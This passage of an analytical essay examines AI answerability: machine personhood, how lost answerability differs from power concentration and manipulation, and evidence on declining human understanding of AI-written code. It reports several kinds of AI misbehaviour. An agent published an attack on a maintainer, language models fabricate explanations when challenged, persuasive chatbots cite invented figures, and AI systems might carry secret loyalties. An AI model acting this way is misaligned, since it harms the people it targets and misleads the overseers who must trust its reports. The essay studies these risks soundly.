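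The comparison fits the stopped payment in one important respect, which is that the claimant's complaint is against the agency. She can hold the agency to its reply even after the official who signed it has retired, so the answer she gets does not have to be one individual's.

But companies reply to complaints through employees who understand them. One of the journal's referees asked whether an organisation is conversable only because its members are. List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation responds to reasons, and that a machine might do so by some other mechanism. He also accepts that people make up a company but only design and use a machine. This difference seems to matter more than he allows. Every conversable company has had people in it, so we cannot learn from companies whether anything could be conversable without people. List establishes that the one who answers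 need not be an individual human, but he does not show that no humans need be involved.

List's practical proposal is more cautious than his theory. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or its legal representatives, can properly be held responsible. Engineers might write moral rules into a system, which makes it easier to check in advance, but nobody has written such rules satisfactorily. They might instead train it on many examples of good decisions, which may capture more of human judgement but is harder to verify. List also supports Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's idea of an "ethical black box", which would record a system's internal states, like a flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions.

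*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also questions whether transferring liability can fill a gap by itself, because a transfer is plausible only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) takes a test for machines from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. To be accountable, an AI agent would have to appreciate its reasons for acting, and be able to defend or alter its actions in response to principled criticism. Chatbots have become much better at appearing to do this since List wrote. They will defend a recommendation and withdraw it when the user objects. But a chatbot that gives way to good and bad objections alike is not responding to reasons, and Vallor and Vierkant note that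 language models often make things up when people challenge them to explain their mistakes. (Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones is a matter for experiment.)

Daniel Tigard wants machines to play a more modest role, giving explanations that help people understand what has happened to them. He accepts that a machine cannot answer as a moral agent. Vallor and Vierkant welcome such explanations, as long as nobody assumes that explaining is all there is to answering.

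### Making the machine a legal person

A legislature could try to avoid these arguments by making machines legal persons. A 2017 European Parliament report, which List quotes, recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, develop the idea further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide and assign as it finds useful. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. They would treat AI systems that cause harm much as maritime law treats ships. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself, and the court can sell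 it if the owners do not come to court and pay. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

This might work well for getting compensation, but it works poorly for getting answers. A ship can't explain anything, though arresting one may lead to an explanation, because the owners want it back and have to deal with the court to get it. Nobody will come forward for a system whose owner is dead, so the analogy fails in the case that Leibo and colleagues find hardest. They could reply that an AI system, unlike a ship, can converse. They do want AI persons to be "addressable", which includes being open to communication as well as to sanctions. In that case, how much personhood helps someone seeking reasons depends on how good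 the system's own replies are.

Personhood could even make things worse for the claimant, because the agency could send her to the system instead of answering her itself. A law on electronic persons might have made Air Canada's argument about its chatbot a respectable defence. List says that nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act because "the algorithm did it", so he wants human representatives as a backup.

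*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that the law cannot hold an AI system responsible for its actions because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. Parliament could grant it personhood, but not intent or capacity. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle, since *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that lay people already spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved. But people can assign some responsibility to a machine without thinking that it can answer for what it did.

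### If the software had good reasons to give

Suppose the benefit agency's software gives the claimant the true and complete reasons for stopping her payment, takes her objections into account, and changes its decision when she is right. What she still lacks, if anything, depends on what went wrong.

Perhaps her March earnings included back pay. She tells the software, it checks with her employer, and her money arrives that afternoon. Most people would prefer this to a sympathetic official who could not open the file. Nobody has apologised for her bad week, and an apology from software would not be worth much, because software has no experience of needing money for rent. But she asked why her payment had stopped and corrected the mistake, so she got nearly everything she wanted.

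She may instead object that 1,400 a month is a cruel limit. The software can tell her why parliament chose that figure, and it might even accept her argument. But it should not raise the limit for the whole country, because parliament never gave it that authority. She needs someone who can either defend the limit or change it. Having feelings has little to do with this, since the official on the telephone has them and can't change the limit either.

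Vallor and Vierkant are most persuasive if the stop was wrong and she lost her flat before anyone corrected it. Even if the software explains the error perfectly and makes sure that it will not happen again, she may still want somebody to understand what losing her home was like, and to find it hard to listen to. Kiener's lorry driver owes the dead child's parents something similar. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* also gives feelings such as resentment an important role in how victims of AI make sense of what has happened to them. If the software said that it was terribly sorry, it would give up nothing by saying so. Someone who thinks that answering consists only of giving reasons will say that she has her answer, which is reasonable for a late payment but much less so for an eviction.

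There is a further difficulty even when feelings are irrelevant. In the thought experiment, the software's reasons are true by stipulation, but the claimant's only evidence for this is the software's own statement. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Robert Sparrow and colleagues argue that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when we may treat their outputs as reasons to believe something. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who ties assertion to a kind of commitment that seems to be missing when a chatbot produces the words. If the software can make no such commitment, the claimant has to treat its statement like the reading on a gas meter, which she can trust if somebody has tested the meter and will answer for its accuracy.

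### The company spokesman

To answer for a decision, a vulnerable human being must also have had some part in it or be able to do something about it. A company spokesman is human, and a claimant could certainly hurt or shame him. But he may have had nothing to do with the decision, have no idea why anyone made it, and be reading from a statement that a lawyer approved. The claimant would be foolish to prefer him to the software just because he is vulnerable. Vallor and Vierkant would probably agree, because their desk agent is in the same position.

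The spokesman has authority to speak for the company. Once he says that a change of address triggered the stop, the company must either stand by the statement or publicly withdraw it. But an agency could give the software's statements the same standing by agreeing to be bound by whatever it tells claimants. The tribunal imposed something close to this on Air Canada. The claimant would then get more from the software than from the spokesman, because she would get the true reasons as well as the agency's commitment to them. If she has lost her flat, though, she may still want to meet the agency's director, who chose to rely on the software, could stop using it, and would have to hear from her in person what it did.

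## How this risk differs from concentrated power and from manipulation

Even if the director agrees to meet the claimant, the claimant may not learn why the payment stopped. The director may not know, and perhaps nobody at the agency can tell her. She may know but refuse to say, because no court or parliament can make her. Or she may give a friendly, convincing explanation that is false, and the claimant may go home satisfied.

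Answerability is lost only when the director doesn't know and can't find out. The director who refuses to answer relies on concentrated power, in which a small group controls others who cannot check it. The director who lies manipulates the claimant by getting around her judgement. Writers on AI often warn of all these dangers together. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) lists them as separate warnings in the Pope's encyclical: a few actors hold most of the data and computing power, disinformation blurs fact and fiction, and AI in war distances people from responsibility.

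### Four questions

| | Lost answerability | Concentrated power | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does anyone intend the outcome? | Often nobody | Often those who gain control | Usually, but not always |
| Does anyone understand the system? | Nobody, or nobody in time | Those in control may understand it fully | Those who use it may, but the people it influences do not |
| What has the affected person lost? | The reasons she is owed | Any say over those who decide | The chance to judge for herself |
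| What would repair it? | Somebody who can find the reasons and has to give them | Courts, elections or rivals that can check those in control | True information and a way to check it |

Intention only partly separates these risks. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes some deliberate routes to power, such as a coup by an official whom military AI systems obey, and others that nobody has to plan. For example, if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have less incentive to look after voters, whose work it no longer taxed.

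Manipulation can be unplanned too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends videos and learns to keep people watching. It might steer viewers into a long series, because people dislike giving up on something after spending hours on it, even if its designers never thought of this. Some definitions of manipulation require an intention to influence someone covertly, but the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. Carroll and colleagues add that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe even when a system learns such behaviour by itself.

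### A ruler who refuses to explain

Imagine a ruler who wrote the rules for a computer system that decides who may travel abroad. The system adds points for telephone calls to exiles, for attending certain funerals and for having a brother in prison, and it refuses a passport to anyone with more than ten points. A woman applies, the system turns her down, and she asks why. The ruler could easily tell her, but he won't, and she has no court to go to.

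To her, this is no different from the benefit agency's recorded message. But if the ruler fell from power, his successor could open the files, read the rules and tell her that her brother's sentence had counted against her. If the system had instead learned its own rules from past cases, and nobody could work out what they were, even a well-meaning new government couldn't tell her any more than the old one did.

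The ruler owes her an answer and has one, but she has no forum that can make him give it. Better tools for explaining software would not help her, because the ruler already understands the system and no one else needs to.

### A public that believes false reasons

Suppose a health ministry closes forty small hospitals to sell the land. It sets up a chatbot to explain the closures, and the chatbot tells everyone who asks that patients survive more often in large hospitals. It quotes invented figures and addresses each person's worries, and most people who talk to it end up in favour of the closures.

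*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. According to the paper, campaigns with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that more inaccurate claims made the AI more persuasive. The ministry's chatbot might therefore have done just as well with true figures, if it could find enough of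 them. Either way, a voter is unlikely to check all 22 claims.

These voters used their judgement, but that doesn't rule out manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that someone can think hard and still work from reasons that are only apparent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that bypassing conscious thought is an unreliable test of manipulation, because we believe much of what other people tell us without deliberating, and they are not usually manipulating us. In the hospitals case, voters reasoned from figures the ministry had made up, and they had no practical way of finding that out.

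The minister knows why the hospitals closed, and a journalist who obtains the minutes can publish the real reason, so answerability has not yet been lost. It would come closer to being lost if the ministry had only trained the chatbot to satisfy callers, and the chatbot had learned by itself that citing survival figures satisfies them. The public would then believe false reasons that nobody had chosen to give, and the ministry might not be able to explain why its chatbot gave those reasons.

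### Three firms and one customer

In a third town, nobody is powerful or dishonest. A bank, an insurer and a letting agency each use software to assess applicants, and each firm's software treats a recent refusal by either of the others as a sign of risk. This rule is sensible on its own. A man misses one payment while he is in hospital. The bank refuses him a loan, which leads the insurer to refuse him cover and then the letting agency to refuse him a flat. When he applies to the bank again, its software counts both refusals against him. He asks each firm why it refused him, and each truthfully replies that the others turned him down.

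None of the firms wanted to shut him out of everything, and none could have done it alone. Each can justify its own rule, but nobody can justify the combined result, or even see it, because no firm has the others' records. The rules are short and simple, so the difficulty doesn't come from machine learning. He needs somebody who can look at all three systems together and has the authority to change something.

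### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Harms like his have a place in *TASRA*, in which the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) sort AI's harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. They borrow their method from safety engineers, who start with a failure and divide up its possible causes until every cause is covered. They admit that a scheme can cover every case and still be useless, for example if it sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

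Their questions come in a fixed order:

- Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of "diffusion of responsibility".
- If there is, did its members expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
- If they did, did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
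- If they did, did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed "willful indifference".
- If they did, were they acting for a state? This separates weapons made by criminals from weapons made by governments.

The three firms leave the tree at the question about a unified group. So does a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People managed to reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible. They also imagine an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then steal because they have no work, and the police use it to decide whom to investigate. Each arrest makes the next prediction worse. (Their most extreme example is a "production web" of companies that run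 without people, which raises the separate question of catastrophe.)

The taxonomy only partly covers lost answerability, because none of its questions is about whether anyone understands the technology. If a single firm built the benefit agency's software and expected it to do good, the stopped payments count as "worse than expected", a category that leaves out the fact that nobody can tell the claimant why she lost her money.

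A society can lose answerability through diffusion of responsibility, but also when a single organisation made everything. The story about "willful indifference" in *TASRA* is another example. A company's automated testing system learns to win customers by getting its users to cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Employees complain, and one of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors find no fault because they cannot make sense of the system. One company is plainly accountable, yet no one can show what its system is doing or why.

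### How each risk feeds the others

Someone with enough power can abolish the forum. A ruler can do this by closing the courts, but 80,000 Hours describes a subtler way. In its invented scenario, a company called Apex AI supplies a government council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. The council keeps meeting, but Apex's systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what members read. The members can still ask questions, but they have to rely on Apex for the answers.

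A milder version already exists. One researcher whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed pointed out that online platforms decide what counts as breaking their own rules, and doubted that anyone could use such rules to hold the companies to account.

Manipulation does harm by supplying answers that nobody has to take responsibility for. Suppose the benefit agency, which can't explain why it stops payments, has a language model send each claimant a plausible reason. The letters would look like good answers because they would cite a rule and give grounds for applying it, but nobody would have checked whether those grounds were related to the decision. Complaints would probably fall, and the director might conclude that claimants were finally getting the explanations they wanted.

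Something similar happened after the OpenClaw agent published its attack on a software maintainer. Nguyen and colleagues report that, by the maintainer's estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. These came mainly from discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent, so readers who had accepted its case against the maintainer had no one they could ask to defend it.

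Lost answerability also helps people who want power. 80,000 Hours worries about AI systems with "secret loyalties", which seem to work normally for an army or a ministry but really serve a few people. Such systems would be hard to detect anyway, and harder if nobody could explain what they did on an ordinary day.

### Where the remedies conflict

The man whom all three firms refused needs someone who understands how their systems interact. *TASRA* proposes institutions that would watch the combined behaviour of algorithms across the world, because audits of one company at a time would miss harms like his. It leaves open whether one central body or many should do this.

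A central body would be the quickest way to get him an answer. But it would hold everyone's loan, insurance and housing records, and it would know which detail to change to make a person unemployable or homeless. The ruler with the passport system would want such an office for that reason. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that closer government oversight of AI companies may stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

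Dividing the work among many bodies avoids this, but it brings back the problem of many hands. Alexander Hamilton cited that problem in *The Federalist 70* (1788) when he argued that the United States should have a single president rather than an executive council. Sharing executive power, he wrote, "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". In New York, the governor and a council made appointments together. When they appointed someone scandalously unfit, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed him for the nomination, and the public could not tell who was at fault.

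Hamilton rejected the idea that sharing power made it safer, because he thought the public could watch one person more closely than several, and that a council of a dozen was small enough to conspire and large enough to hide who had done what. But he could assume that someone who decides alone knows why she decided. The director of the benefit agency might have sole charge of it, while the whole country watched, and still be unable to explain why it stopped someone's benefit.

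*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and much depends on whether people can contest decisions. This is right, but it doesn't explain how to set up the office. A partial solution is to separate the power to inspect these systems from the power to control them. A single office could have the right to inspect all three firms' software but not to alter anyone's score, and it could owe explanations to the courts, to parliament and to the man himself. Some of the conflict would remain, since knowing everyone's records is a kind of power even for people who can't give orders.

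Protecting whistleblowers, which 80,000 Hours recommends, avoids this trade-off because it gives nobody new control over anyone's records. It would help against the ruler and the health ministry, whose staff know the truth. It would do little for the claimant, because a whistleblower can only reveal what somebody knows.

### Whether it all comes down to power

A critic might reply that these distinctions miss the point, because the gap in answerability always benefits someone, usually someone who could close it. On this view, lost answerability is just concentrated power as experienced by the people subject to it.

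Nguyen and colleagues argue that even if engineers made every system understandable, the gap would persist because of the pursuit of profit and differences in power. They also think market power shields some firms from rules that nominally apply to them. In the story about the failed audit, the company did not want to understand a system that was making it rich.

But "always benefits someone" is too weak a test, since hailstorms benefit glaziers. To show that lost answerability is a power problem, the critic has to show that the benefit explains why the gap arose or why it lasts. This looks doubtful for the three firms, because each has turned away a customer who would have paid. Arendt's rule by nobody, which she calls "a tyranny without a tyrant" (quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Our Crisis of Disempowerment*), also counts against the critic, because it leaves people powerless without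 putting anyone in control.

Evidence from banks whose own models have lost them money, or from new governments eager to expose what their predecessors' software did, could help to settle this. These organisations have the motive, access and authority to find out why a system did something, so they should be able to do so if power is the whole explanation. If they usually get an explanation within weeks, the critic is largely right, and the benefit agency could probably explain its stops too if someone forced it to. If they usually fail, part of the problem is ignorance, which no transfer of power will fix. The comparison would have to exclude failures that happened because somebody chose not to keep records, since the critic could fairly attribute those to power.

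The OpenClaw case counts slightly against the critic, since even the agent's operator could not say why it wrote the attack, and it is hard to see who gained from that. One case can cast doubt on the critic's claim if it is meant to hold always, but not if it is meant to hold usually. Whether the critic is right about her agency matters a great deal to the claimant. If the critic is wrong, the claimant could win the right to summon the director before a tribunal, and the director could truthfully testify that nobody knows the answer.

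## Whether institutions still understand their own systems

Suppose the director testifies that nobody knows why the software stopped the payment. A good tribunal would ask her exactly what nobody knows. Her testimony could be true even if the agency has excellent figures on how often the software is right and its engineers can install a new version within days. People at an institution can understand a system in at least four ways, and can have one kind of understanding without the others.

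### Four things to know about a system

| What people at the institution know | At the benefit agency | How an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the system works | Ninety-seven stops in a hundred are correct | Compare a sample of stops with the full case files |
| How it works | A change of address raises the score by a certain amount when certain other facts are present | Ask staff to predict the scores of claims they haven't seen |
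| Why people built it that way | Someone wanted to catch claimants who kept drawing benefit for an old flat, and thought this worth some delay to honest ones | Ask for a record of the decision, or for the person who made it |
| How to change it safely | Staff can remove the address rule, or switch the system off, and know what will happen to everyone else's payments | Ask them to try it on a copy |

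For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin knowing that it worked but not how. An engineer may be able to explain every line of an old program without knowing why a former colleague wanted a particular rule. Engineers can also retrain a model they do not understand, although only careful tests will show whether the change was safe.

People who question the agency need different things from this table. The claimant needs to know how the software treated her claim and why the agency thinks that was fair. The parliamentary committee that approved the purchase mainly wants to know that the software works. A new minister who wants to get rid of it needs to know how to remove it without stopping everybody's rent payments.

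The engineers who built a learned model had reasons for choosing its training data and for what they trained it to predict. But nobody had a reason for the weight it gives to, say, a change of address, so no search of the records will find one.

### Complexity and intellectual debt

The political theorist Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology* in 1977, a year after Weizenbaum's book about programs that nobody understands. Winner argued that large technical systems can become too complex for the people supposedly in control of them to understand. Most people have little idea how electricity reaches their homes, and each expert knows only one part of the system and takes the rest on trust.

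No one person in an institution understands the whole of its systems, but that is not in itself a reason to worry. Nobody understands the whole of a hospital either, yet a patient who asks why she is taking a particular drug can get a good answer if her question reaches the pharmacist. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, define a group as having collective understanding if its members understand different parts of a subject, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing all this as people leave and evidence changes.

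Winner's experts might easily pass this test. The benefit agency fails it if the only engineer who knew about the address rule has retired, or if she still works there but the official who answers the phone has never heard of her.

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described a different way of falling behind, which he called "intellectual debt". People take on this debt when they use something because it works and put off finding out how. Aspirin is one of his examples too, though researchers eventually found out what the drug does in the body. Zittrain worries that machine learning lets people build up such debts much faster.

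He also worries about what happens when systems that nobody fully understands begin to interact. He recalls a used textbook about flies that two booksellers were offering on Amazon for more than a million dollars a copy. Each seller's software set its price based on the other's. A biologist worked out both rules by watching the prices change, which was possible because there were only two sellers and the rules were simple.

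The debt metaphor shows why people are tempted to put off explanations, but it is misleading about who bears the consequences. A borrower usually has to repay the loan herself. The agency saves money by using software it does not understand, while most of the harm falls on the woman who loses her rent money. The agency therefore gets nothing like a rising interest bill to warn it that it has put off too many explanations.

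### A letter to the Queen

Well before modern AI, highly educated people lost track of a financial system they had built themselves. In November 2008, on a visit to the London School of Economics, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting to discuss her question, and in July 2009 the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her the meeting's conclusions.

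They told her that many people had foreseen some of it. Banks employed large numbers of risk managers, and several experts had warned about imbalances in the world economy. But the risk managers mostly judged particular loans and securities, and hardly anyone judged the risk to the system as a whole. People seemed to be doing their own jobs properly. The letter's main explanation was "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

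The bankers who bundled mortgages into securities mostly knew how they had put them together and why. They believed the system worked because it had made money for years, during which American house prices had mostly risen. Very few people knew how the whole system would behave if prices fell across the country, and nobody knew how to change it safely. When the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, a large money-market fund that held Lehman's debt was in trouble within a day. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and within a week the government had to guarantee those funds.

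The letter answering the Queen was also flawed, because it blamed a failure of collective imagination and so held no one in particular responsible. Geoffrey Hodgson and several other economists wrote to her the following month to say that the letter had overlooked how economists are trained. They thought the profession rewarded mathematical technique at the expense of knowledge about real institutions. Bankers whose bonuses depended on the next deal also had little reason to think about the whole system. Some of the ignorance was therefore convenient, as the critic who attributes everything to power would expect.

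But this does not fully explain it, since many of the banks that misjudged the system lost enormous sums, and some collapsed. The official American inquiry had the legal power to compel testimony and the release of documents, but in 2011 its ten members still published three conflicting accounts of what had caused the crisis.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how something similar could happen within one organisation. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the doubts and assumptions in the original get lost. Hill calls this "qualification attrition".

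At the benefit agency, an engineer might report that the software is right ninety-seven times in a hundred for people with steady wages, and that nobody has tested it on people with irregular incomes. If the director's briefing contains only the number, she will think the software is known to work for all claimants, when it is known to work only for some. Making the system easier to explain would not prevent this, because the information is lost between the engineer and the director.

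Hill offers a theory without data and accepts that human analysts and advisers have long caused the same problem. He thinks AI may make it worse by producing more summaries more quickly and by making it easy to write explanations that look complete.

### Who writes the code and who reads it

Software companies offer current evidence because they record who wrote and who reviewed each change to a program. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records have gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

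These are a company's figures about its own product, and they do not directly measure what anyone knows. Engineers can understand programs they did not write, as they have to when they join a software company. Anthropic says that Claude's code is becoming easier for engineers to understand and build on. Many of its staff thought the code was worse than human work in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. But the company also quotes an employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

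In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to the definition quoted by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that a person could do all three without understanding the work. The 26 per cent figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

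Someone who supervises in this way knows what she asked for, and probably knows that the result passed its tests. She would have to read the code or ask about it to know how it works or why Claude wrote it that way. Code review at companies should help, since a colleague reads a proposed change before anyone merges it. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well.

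Bodkin and colleagues looked at code review in public software projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. If a small group of accounts that submit changes in bulk is left out, people still reviewed most changes, and the share reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent for changes with no sign of AI use. But by the end, the number of review comments per line had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46 per cent for the rest.

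Each line of code was getting less discussion, which matters to anyone who later has to explain a particular line. Reviewers may not have become less attentive, though. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as before, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as ever, spread over more lines.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged. The firm reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about nine in ten changes as written by AI.

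The number of changes tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Throughout, people approved about half of all changes without writing anything.

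The results are mildly reassuring about whether the software still worked. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Such measures miss outages, defects that take time to appear and code that is hard to maintain, He and colleagues warn. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a gradual one.

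The decline in review is more relevant to whether people know how the software works and how to change it safely, since reviewing is one way for a second person to learn what a program does. But the study did not test what anyone understood. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing to say, or may not have read it at all. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size that the same developer had made in the same month, those with the AI label received slightly more human comments than the others.

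After the firm's developers started using AI, their output rose by about 44 per cent in code begun since 2022 but by only about 12 per cent in older code, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Old code may be hard to change quickly because few people remember why it was written that way, but the older programs also used older technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations. It covers a single firm that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it, and the developers chose when to start using it.

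AI can also help people read code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers reported using AI to understand proposed changes or to guide their review. That figure would include both reviewers who question an AI system about a difficult change, and may understand it better than they would have alone, and reviewers who read a two-line summary and click "approve".

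### Learning and forgetting

The difference between those two reviewers also appears in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a programming library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without help. In the first two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

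Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. The first group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

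Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. Two others had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

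The experiment is evidence about whether people know how a program works and, through the questions about errors, whether they know how to change it safely. It studied people learning something new, over about an hour, with a chatbot that is now old. Shen and Tamkin suspect that AI agents would reduce learning further, because people who hand over a whole task do not have to think up questions, but they did not test this. The experiment also can't show whether experienced people forget what they already know.

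The best-known evidence on that comes from medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

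A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the examinations were not randomly assigned, so the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

If the result is right, these doctors became worse at working without the software, even though they lost no knowledge of how it works. A hospital with such doctors could not simply return to its earlier standard if it had to switch the software off, and it would know less than it thinks about how to change its system safely. It might also find it harder to tell whether the system works, because a doctor who misses more growths herself is less likely to notice when the software misses one.

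### Looking inside the models

All this evidence concerns what people know about systems they build or use. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, are learning things about them that nobody knew before.

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic asked one of its models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Later that year Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied how the same model determines where to end a line in text of a fixed width. They found where it tracks the number of characters already in the line and how it compares that number with the line's maximum length. They could then design strings of characters that disrupted the count.

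This is knowledge of how a system works, and it counts against the claim that nobody can find out why a learned model produced a given output. It may also help people change such systems safely. If the benefit agency's engineers could find and switch off the part of their model that responds to a change of address, they could tell the claimant with some confidence whether her change of address had cost her the money.

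At present this takes specialists a lot of work. The researchers who studied the Dallas example said their methods satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Counting characters is also a much narrower task than judging a benefit claim. Newer methods may do better, but even Bodkin and colleagues, who want AI companies to stop work that their own staff cannot explain, do not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

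Better methods might show that, in past cases, people who had moved were overpaid more often. An official would still have to decide whether that justifies withholding this woman's rent.

### Proofs that nobody understands

People can be certain of a result and have very little idea why it holds. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows, whether or not anyone understands the idea behind it. Mathematicians had a similar experience in 1976, when a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map by checking well over a thousand cases. Many of them accepted the theorem but felt that they still did not know why it was true.

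AI may make this common. Zhu and colleagues mention the AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released, with supporting proof files, in October 2026. They also cite a warning from winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists fear that people who treat mathematics as a test of how many problems AI can solve may put producing solutions ahead of understanding them.

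For the claimant, though, certainty without understanding could be very useful. Suppose the agency's software had a machine-checked proof that it stops a payment only when the earnings on file exceed 1,400 a month. Even if an AI system had written both the code and the proof, and the official on the telephone knew nothing about the code, he could still tell her truthfully that her payment stopped because the agency's records put her earnings above the limit, and she could dispute the figure. He would know that the software works, in a much stronger sense than the ninety-seven per cent gives him, without needing to know how. He would also know that parliament chose the limit for a reason.

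This shows that people can sometimes answer for a system whose workings they do not understand, as long as they understand the rule it follows. That only works if someone can state the rule in advance. The agency can do that for an earnings limit, but it bought a learned model because nobody could write down exactly what a suspicious claim looks like. A proof also can't show that the rule is fair, or that it is the one people meant to adopt.

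### Understanding as a requirement

Zhu and colleagues propose that engineers should treat human understanding as a system requirement, like speed or security. Before building a system, they would specify who needs to understand what, for what purpose, and how to check that they do. One of their suggestions is to let people learn alongside the automated work. For example, an AI system might repair a fault and deploy the repair at once, while an engineer reproduces the fault on a copy of the system and tries her own repairs. Another is to check that a new team understands a system before the old team leaves.

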